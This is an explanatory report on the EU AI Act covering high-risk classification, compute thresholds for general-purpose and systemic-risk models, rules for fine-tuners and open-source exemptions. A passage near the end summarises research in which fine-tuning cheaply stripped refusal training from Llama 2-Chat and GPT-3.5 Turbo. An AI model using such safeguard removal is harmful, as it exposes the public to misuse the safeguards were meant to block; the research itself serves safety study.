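Consumer and industry groups both criticised the political deal of May 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer organisation BEUC said it weakened key protections, while the trade groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity. Banks seem to have welcomed the delay, judging by the headline of Clancy (2026), *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. They still face the same rules in December 2027, because the Omnibus removed no uses from Annex III. Industry gained mainly on timing and products.

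### A lift taken through both routes

Suppose a manufacturer sells an office lift with three AI features. One controls the doors, another groups passengers by destination to shorten waiting times, and the third uses a lobby camera to recognise employees and call the lift for their floor.

The door controller is high-risk under the product route. Lifts are in Section A of Annex I, and EU law requires a notified body to be involved in assessing them. The controller is a safety component under Article 3(14) and Article 6(1b) because the doors could close on someone if it fails. This holds even though it may not fulfil a safety function, since the maker may describe it as a way to move people efficiently. The European Commission uses a similar door system as an example in its draft. The high-risk duties will apply to the controller from 2 August 2028.

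The lift's grouping software only improves efficiency, and if it fails, people wait longer, so Article 6(1a) keeps it out of the high-risk category. That would change if the maker also let the software override the door sensors or the weight limit. Annex III covers neither feature, because its entries on critical infrastructure include digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not lifts.

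The lobby camera, by contrast, is not a safety component under the product route, because its failure would only send someone to the wrong floor. But it is probably a remote biometric identification system under Annex III, because it identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces with a database. The high-risk duties would apply to it from 2 December 2027, eight months before they would apply to the doors.

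The manufacturer could avoid this by storing each employee's face data on a badge and having a reader confirm that the person at the lift matches the badge. The European Commission places this one-to-one verification outside the category. The definition therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to choose the less intrusive design, since the building no longer needs a camera that can identify everyone who walks past.

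### How many systems are high-risk

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In March 2023, appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tested that estimate in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. Its researchers used the draft law to classify 106 AI systems from ordinary business functions. They classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk. They could not tell whether the other 40% were high-risk, so the true share in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

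The sample was not randomly selected from the market, so 18% is a poor estimate of the share across the EU. The 40% is more informative because it measures how often people who had studied the draft closely could not apply it to a real system. An earlier survey of 113 AI start-ups, in which appliedAI also took part, found that at least a third expected to be in the high-risk category. This is weaker evidence because the start-ups were judging their own products under a draft without the final exceptions, and they had an interest in making the burden look large.

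Both exercises predate the final Act, so the 2023 figures are not a reliable guide to the law today. The exceptions have probably taken some systems whose status was unclear out of the high-risk category, while the profiling rule has put others in it, particularly in employment. The new paragraphs in Article 6 answer some product safety questions about comfort and efficiency features, but makers still have to work out what would happen if each feature failed.

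The Commission's guidelines were supposed to clear up many of these cases long before companies had to comply. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, four days before the Omnibus entered into force. The final version will therefore have to replace the old definition of a safety component and explain Articles 6(1a) to (1c). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in May that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, which would leave providers of listed systems about eleven months to check their classifications against it.

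## What counts as a general-purpose AI model in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies general-purpose AI models by what they can do rather than what they are for, and treats the most capable of them as posing "systemic risk". The Commission's April 2021 proposal included neither category, but negotiators added both later and settled the main terms in December 2023.

### How the category came about

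Under the 2021 proposal, a company that sold a text generator with no particular purpose would have had few duties, even if hundreds of customers built hiring tools on it. In December 2022, the governments in the Council adopted a version to try to close this gap. It would have required a general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use to meet the high-risk requirements, with adaptations the Commission would make later. A provider could have avoided this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith.

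OpenAI lobbied against classifying general-purpose AI systems as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME, draws on documents that the magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 and, according to the Commission's record, worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September, the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper in which it argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on whoever applied a model to a sensitive use.

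OpenAI made two narrower requests in the paper. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified a generative system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also asked them to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check.

The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It created a category of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their providers would have had to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for". OpenAI replied that it had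 commented on the draft at policymakers' request.

The documents show what OpenAI wanted but not how much it influenced the Act. The Council received the same white paper and still adopted its high-risk plan three months later. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also drew lawmakers' attention to the models themselves. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label but ended up with duties that the 2021 proposal would not have imposed.

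By October 2023 negotiators were moving towards heavier duties for the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They feared that binding rules would hold back European firms trying to catch up with American ones. Euractiv linked the French and German positions to lobbying by two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was working with Mistral. Opponents replied that without binding rules, small firms would be responsible for faults in models they could not inspect.

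The compromise of December 2023 has two tiers. Providers of all general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties and must inform the firms that build on their models, with some relief for open-source models. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The duties are binding and the Commission can fine providers, so France, Germany and Italy did not get the voluntary system they wanted. The codes they proposed remain only as one way for a provider to show that it complies.

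In July 2025, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* listed Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as makers of models that the rules would cover. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

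### The definition and the 10^23 threshold

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model. The Act treats a model on its own as a component, which becomes an AI system once a developer adds other parts, such as a user interface.

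Lawmakers did not specify how many tasks make a wide range. They came closest in recital 98, which treats models as able to perform a wide range of tasks when they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from "a large amount of data" by self-supervision. The recital gives no figure for the amount of data. In self-supervision, a model learns from data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text.

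The Commission replaced both quantities with a single number in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which it published on 18 July 2025. For a typical large language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

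The Commission considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language (including speech and computer code), images from text or video from text. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The Commission's criterion, that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text, is only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets it because it generates text, but the Commission would not count the model as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same goes for a model that only turns lyrics into songs. A chess model trained with the same amount of compute doesn't meet the criterion. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it is versatile enough. Most providers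 can now settle the question with a calculation, but the maker of a fairly versatile music generator still has to judge whether its model's range of tasks is wide enough to count.

The EU AI Office proposed a broader criterion in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, opened in April 2025. The draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and covered models that generated text or images. The Commission explains that academics and non-profit groups had trained some of the models behind this lower figure purely for research, so the Commission replaced them with more typical ones. The law firm Freshfields notes that fewer models will be presumed to qualify as a result.

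The threshold still matches recital 98 only roughly. One of the Commission's eight new reference models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because it needed only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another, the 600-million-parameter model above, exceeds the threshold with far fewer parameters than the recital mentions.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
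| Types of output | Text or images | Text, speech, or images or video from text |
| The provider trains its own model further | A new model above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP (3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties) | Still the same model |
| Another firm modifies the model | The firm becomes a provider above the same fixed amounts | The firm becomes a provider above one third of the original compute |
| Accepted error in compute estimates | 5% | 30% |

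The change for providers that further develop their own models matters most to large laboratories. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, points out that the compute threshold for creating a new model now applies only to downstream firms. A laboratory that adds months of reasoning training to an existing base model updates its documentation instead of starting again, but it must keep assessing systemic risks for as long as the model exists.

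Models that a company never releases are harder to classify. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission nevertheless treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Under recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a recital cannot override an article. A company that uses an unreleased model only for its own research can therefore argue that the Act doesn't yet apply. That argument is weaker if the model also writes code for products that the company sells in Europe.

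### Systemic risk and how to rebut it

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its possible harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

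A general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. If its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include benchmark results and the number of business users. When negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, the Commission expected the threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

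A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. Because developers reserve computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. The provider can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification, and the European Commission sets out how this works:

1. The provider submits evidence that the model will not match the most advanced ones, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores and details of the architecture and training data. It has the burden of proof.
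2. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. It also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.
3. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has had the systemic-risk duties since the model first met the condition. Submitting arguments does not suspend them.
4. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

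A provider can't use its safety measures to show that its model falls outside the category. The Commission reasons that a model still poses risks if someone has to keep them under control.

The compute threshold is fixed, but the definition changes as the technology advances. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the most advanced in 2023. A new model trained with the same compute and 2023 methods would be far behind the best ones in December 2026, so its provider should have a good case for rebuttal. The provider would still have to notify the Commission, assemble the evidence and carry out the duties while waiting for an answer.

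### Firms that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act does not say when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission chose a relative measure because training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data.

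Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A firm that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of that compute, or 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune of 5 × 10^23 FLOP uses one sixtieth, so the firm has no duties as a model provider. If the firm cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

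| Original compute (FLOP) | Does the modifier know it? | Threshold for the modifier | Compute of the modification | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | Yes | 10^25 | 5 × 10^23 | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | Yes | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes, with the systemic-risk duties |
| 3 × 10^25 | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Yes, with the systemic-risk duties |
| 8 × 10^24 | Yes | 2.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | No |
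| 8 × 10^24 | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | 10^23 | Yes |

The last two rows show that the same fine-tune can have opposite results depending on whether the firm knows the original model's training compute. For the smaller model, the fallback threshold is about one-eightieth of the real one. A firm can avoid this by asking for the compute figure or estimating it from the formula, but developers of closed models often publish neither their parameter counts nor the size of their training data.

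A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification and the data it used, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the firm takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission believes that few modifications pass the one-third threshold today. It leaves open whether the original provider counts as the modifier when a firm fine-tunes a model through that provider's interface and never controls the weights (the model's parameters).

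The Commission dropped another rule from the draft. Under it, a firm whose modification pushed an ordinary model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP would have taken on the systemic-risk duties. The EU AI Office had explained that without the rule, nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks. Lobbyists opposed the rule in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register. They argued that it could make a small company responsible for a frontier-scale model because of a tiny change, and that firms might avoid minor safety fixes to stay below the threshold.

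The objection to the draft rule is fair, but the final rule leaves a gap. Suppose a firm adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The addition is only 31% of the original compute, so the firm does not normally become a provider. The original model was below 10^25, so its provider has no systemic-risk duties either. Nobody has to assess the modified model's systemic risks unless the Commission decides that the change was significant anyway or designates the model. The Commission could have closed the gap without catching tiny changes by applying the draft rule only above a minimum size, such as a tenth of the original compute.

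### How well training compute measures capability

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. One problem is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large "parent" model, because the Commission does not count the compute that went into the parent. It does count compute used to generate private training data, including output the developer discards, but not compute used to generate publicly available data.

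A developer could train a parent model with a trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens of private training text with that model would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because generation doesn't adjust the model's weights. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including this text, would take another 3 × 10^24. The small model's total would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, although it learned from a parent trained with thirty times the threshold. The lobbyists also wanted to leave out the synthetic data, because developers cannot easily trace which generated text ends up in the final training set. That would have lowered the total to 3 × 10^24.

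Compute used at run time doesn't count either. Many current models give better answers when they reason longer or try several solutions, and developers can improve results further by connecting them to tools. The EU AI Office excluded these gains in its draft because they come after training. Two systems can therefore run on the same model with the same legal status, even though one can solve problems the other can't.

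Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute. In November 2026 OpenAI published its base models' pretraining loss on the company's own code, which measures how badly the models predict code they have not seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would suggest a slowdown. Larger training runs may explain part of the acceleration, but better methods probably explain much of it. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 may therefore be more capable than one trained with 3 × 10^25 in 2024, yet the Act presumes systemic risk only for the older model.

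The number of models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts, with 90% confidence intervals, between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 FLOP, the figure that California and New York use. Under the same forecast, the count would grow much more steadily with a relative threshold. A law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would add about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A relative threshold would also better fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. However, a company would need to know the size of its competitors' training runs, which they often keep secret.

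According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Lobbyists asked for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision combined with a way to rebut the presumption. Article 51(3) (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

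LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus left the figure unchanged, and it is still 10^25 in December 2026.

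People who call the threshold outdated often disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The growing number of models above 10^25 is a reason to raise it, because providers of models well behind the best ones have to notify the Commission and argue their case. But distillation and better training methods are reasons to lower it, because capable models now need less compute. No single compute figure can solve both problems. Raising the threshold to 10^26, for example, would free many ordinary models from the presumption but leave more efficient, powerful ones outside it.

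Defenders of compute as the measure reply that a regulator needs to know which models to look at before they are on the market. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once the model exists. In 2025, the EU AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to be reliable legal criteria. The lobbyists would prefer capability tests, but even they accepted compute as the best numerical measure for the time being. They argued that the quality of training data matters more than its volume, and that spending is even less closely related to capability.

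There is a good case for using compute as a first filter, but its two kinds of mistake are not equally easy to correct. When the threshold covers a weak model, the provider has good reason to tell the Commission and can submit evidence. When it misses a strong one, the provider has no duty or incentive to notify anyone, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to notice the model and start a designation. The most useful reform may therefore be to require providers of models below the threshold to report benchmark results too, at least when their models perform nearly as well as the leading ones.

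### Who supervises systems built on a provider's own model

The definition of a general-purpose model also helps decide which authority supervises an AI system. Under the original Article 75, the AI Office could supervise systems built on their provider's own model. The 2026 version, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, makes this authority exclusive and extends it to systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also gives the office authority over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, whoever made the model.

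National authorities, rather than the Office, still supervise some of these systems: those related to products under EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, and those for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. If a bank trained its own language model and used it to score borrowers, its usual financial supervisor would normally remain in charge.

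The exclusive authority generally applies only to providers. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would check whether OpenAI had met its duties, while a national authority would check the employers that used the tool. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

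The Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority for these systems, including inspections, and can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. A provider gets one interpretation of the law instead of 27, but enforcement against the largest AI companies depends heavily on the staff and priorities of a single office. Lawmakers added a requirement that the Office receive adequate resources.

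The compute thresholds can therefore determine who supervises a hiring tool. If a start-up trains its own narrow text model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the model is probably not general-purpose, and a national authority supervises the tool. If it instead trains a versatile model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the AI Office would supervise the tool. A firm that licenses a model and lightly fine-tunes it remains under the national authority's supervision. If the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission would regard the firm as the provider of the modified model, and the AI Office would probably supervise its hiring tool.

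## Who qualifies for the EU's open-source exemptions

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Developers of AI models also use the term, although many publish only the weights and withhold the training data and code. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, on conditions that several of the best-known "open" models don't meet.

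### Systems, models and components

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems with a free and open-source licence, unless they reach the market as high-risk systems or are covered by Article 5, on banned practices, or Article 50, on transparency. The article keeps its original wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

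These exceptions remove most of the exemption's benefit. Article 50 covers systems that interact with people or generate text, images, audio or video, so the law firm A&O Shearman concludes in *Zooming in on AI* that the exemption may have little practical effect. The provider of an open-source chatbot must still make sure people are told that it is a machine. An open-source program that sorts support tickets is exempt, but a commercial one would have almost no duties anyway.

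Article 2(12) may matter more for hiring software. A developer might publish an open-source program that removes duplicate CVs and claim the high-risk exception for narrow procedural tasks. The program would then not be high-risk, so Article 2(12), read literally, would exempt it from the whole Act, including the duties to document the exception and register the program. A company selling the same program would have to do both. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, because in 2026 they kept registration as a check on such self-assessments.

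Article 53(2), whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for the authorities and from informing firms that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that "allows for the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model" and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. Article 54(6) also exempts qualifying non-EU providers from having to appoint a representative in the EU.

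Providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Recital 104 of the AI Act explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or how its developer complied with copyright law. Models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, get no exemption, whatever their licence.

Article 25(4) requires makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, people who publish free and open-source tools, services, processes or components need no such agreement, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. Someone who publishes a library for cleaning data therefore needs no agreement with a hiring-software company that uses it, but the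 developer of an open-weight language model used by that company will need one once the high-risk rules apply, even though the developer may not know who has downloaded the model.

The Digital Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of items whose suppliers need an agreement, but not to the list of exempt items. A narrow open-source model, such as one that only reads handwriting, is therefore exempt only if it counts as a component. The European Commission's *Recital 89* suggests that it does, by referring to AI components "other than general-purpose AI models".

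### The Commission's test for models

The Act's articles don't define a free and open-source licence. The European Commission set out its interpretation for models in the guidelines of July 2025. Under these, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the relief is lost if any of those rights is missing. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

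- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its parts
- a duty to get a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence may still require users to credit the developer, keep the copyright notice or release modified versions on comparable terms. A provider may also verify who is downloading the model for security reasons, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin.

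The Commission is less clear about licence terms that restrict unsafe uses. In one paragraph it accepts no restrictions on use beyond requirements for attribution and comparable licensing. Later it allows terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The later passage probably prevails because it is more specific, but a developer whose licence forbids many uses can't be sure of qualifying for the exemptions.

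The published information must at least cover the model's types of input and output, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. An open-source provider must still disclose some of what a closed provider must tell its business customers, but it does not have to publish its training code or data.

A provider that charges for a model can lose the exemptions even if the licence qualifies. The Commission counts a model as monetised if it is free for academics but not for companies, if users have to buy support to make it work, or if the only access is through the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site. A model also counts as monetised if users must provide personal data, unless the provider uses the data only for security. A company that gives away the weights can keep the exemptions while selling optional hosting, support or a premium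 version. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation.

### Llama, Apache and Kimi

Meta's licences for Llama 2, 3 and 4 fail the test. If a company's products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, the company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Few companies are that large, but the Commission's third example describes this kind of term. Meta's usage policy for Llama 4 also withholds rights to the multimodal models (which process images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU. That is hard to reconcile with a right of access for anyone interested.

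Losing the relief matters little to Meta, because closed providers have the same documentation duties and large companies can meet them. The licence is irrelevant for the biggest Llama models because their training compute is well above the systemic-risk threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

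Meta took a different course with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, which it released in August 2026 under Apache 2.0 (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). This standard software licence allows any use, including in closed commercial products, and mainly requires people to keep the legal notices, so Muse Glimmer passes the licence test. Its training would exceed 10^25 FLOP only if Meta had trained it on more than about 56 trillion tokens or had used a lot of compute in later training, so the relief probably applies.

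The larger Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, may not qualify, whatever its licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Only the active parameters count in the compute formula, so about 40 trillion training tokens would take the model past the compute threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to the total.

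Chinese laboratories often use permissive licences. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the standard MIT licence with one added condition: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Like Llama's, this condition depends on scale, but it requires large users only to credit the model, not to get permission. The Commission accepts attribution requirements, so Kimi K2 probably keeps the exemptions. Its 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens imply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training phase, under a third of the systemic-risk threshold.

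| Model | Licence | Passes the licence test? | Relief from documentation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | Meta's own, with a user threshold | No | No, and presumed to have systemic risk |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral's research licence, non-commercial | No | No |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Probably |
| Kimi K2 | MIT with a display condition | Probably | Probably |

### The argument over the word "open"

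The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit that approves open-source software licences, published its own Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires developers to publish more than the Commission's test does, but is less strict about monetisation.

| | Commission's test | OSI definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public |
| Training code | Not required | Public |
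| Training data | Not required, though a separate duty calls for a public summary | Enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| Limits on use | Proportionate safety terms allowed | None |
| Charging for the model | Ends the relief | Allowed |

The OSI says that Llama is not open source, and in 2024 its director, Stefano Maffulli, accused Meta of polluting the term. Meta replied that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that older definitions don't fit modern models. Some free-software advocates criticised the OSI's definition as too loose because it lets a developer describe the training data without releasing it. By October 2026 Meta was calling Muse Spark Open an "open-weight" model, the term that critics of its Llama marketing prefer.

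*Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's idea of open source minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor any practical chance of reproducing a model. Lawmakers justified the exemptions partly by saying that open models are highly transparent, but a developer can satisfy the Commission even if outsiders cannot check what data the model was trained on. The definition is looser still for AI systems, since the Commission's licence test covers only models. Iana Kazeeva, a researcher in Austria, criticises Article 2(12) for exempting open-source systems without defining them precisely.

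### Who wanted an exemption

In spring 2023, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training datasets, worked with academic researchers to organise a letter to the European Parliament. They argued that open models let independent scientists study safety, and that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on a few large foreign companies. That June, Parliament voted to exempt open-source AI components but excluded foundation models from the exemption. The next month GitHub, where developers share code, and Hugging Face, which hosts models, published a paper with LAION, Creative Commons and other groups. They objected that Parliament's text would put much the same burden on a volunteer project as on a commercial laboratory, and argued that uploading a component to a public repository should not by itself trigger duties.

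The final AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, which Parliament's version had not done. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the provider of a model is the person who uploads it, not the repository, so Hugging Face isn't responsible for the models it hosts. Uploading a general-purpose model still counts as placing it on the market, so the uploader needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

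Companies promoting open models made broader arguments. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the law to regulate products rather than models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. Both companies benefit commercially when others build on their models, which is a reason to judge the arguments on their merits. Developers raised similar objections to SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill.

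The think tank Center for Data Innovation argued in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) that complex rules are hardest on projects whose contributors have no company behind them. The Commission's guidelines address this only in part. When a model is developed for a collaboration, the Commission decides case by case who the provider is, usually the coordinator but sometimes the collaboration itself. A loose group of volunteers may struggle to say who its coordinator is.

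### Meta and the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary, recognised way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it on 18 July 2025, the day the Commission published its guidelines. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He complained that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI had said it would sign, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral and other European firms had asked for a two-year delay to the Act, but the Commission declined.

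Refusing to sign the code did not free Meta from any duty. A provider that hasn't signed has to explain how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. The Commission warns that such providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing would have helped Meta most with its largest models, since the provider of an open-source model without systemic risk has little to demonstrate beyond compliance with the copyright and training summary requirements.

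### Weights that nobody can recall

The safety argument against the exemption starts from the permanence of publication. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a provider recall a dangerous model from the market. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply within hours, but one that has published the weights can take down only its own copy, not the ones on other people's computers.

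Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The largest version then refused only about 1% of the requests on one test. At $2 an hour, $200 buys 100 hours on a processor that performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, or about 4 × 10^20 FLOP in total. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for this model. Anyone could therefore remove the safeguards and publish the result without taking on any of the Act's duties for model providers.

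Meta kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model than Muse Spark Open, proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance in explaining the company's approach. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026). This training reduces casual misuse, but experiments like Lermen's suggest that it won't stop someone determined to undo it.

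Defenders of openness reply that closed models have weak safeguards too. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's paid service, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could at least close accounts and change the service afterwards. The defenders' better argument is that outsiders need weights to find many flaws, as Lermen's team did. Independent researchers can examine a published model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments without asking the company that made it.

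They also point out that the exemption is narrow, and they are largely right. Abolishing it would not oblige anyone to make a model safer, because providers of closed models below the systemic-risk threshold have no duty to assess or reduce systemic risks either. The exemption's main drawback is that it leaves the Commission with less information. Closed providers must keep a record of their training, testing and evaluation results that the AI Office can request, and exempt providers need not. That record would help the Commission spot unusually capable models below the threshold. The Commission can still demand information from exempt providers, but it has little means of enforcing the demand against a laboratory in Beijing with no representative in the EU.

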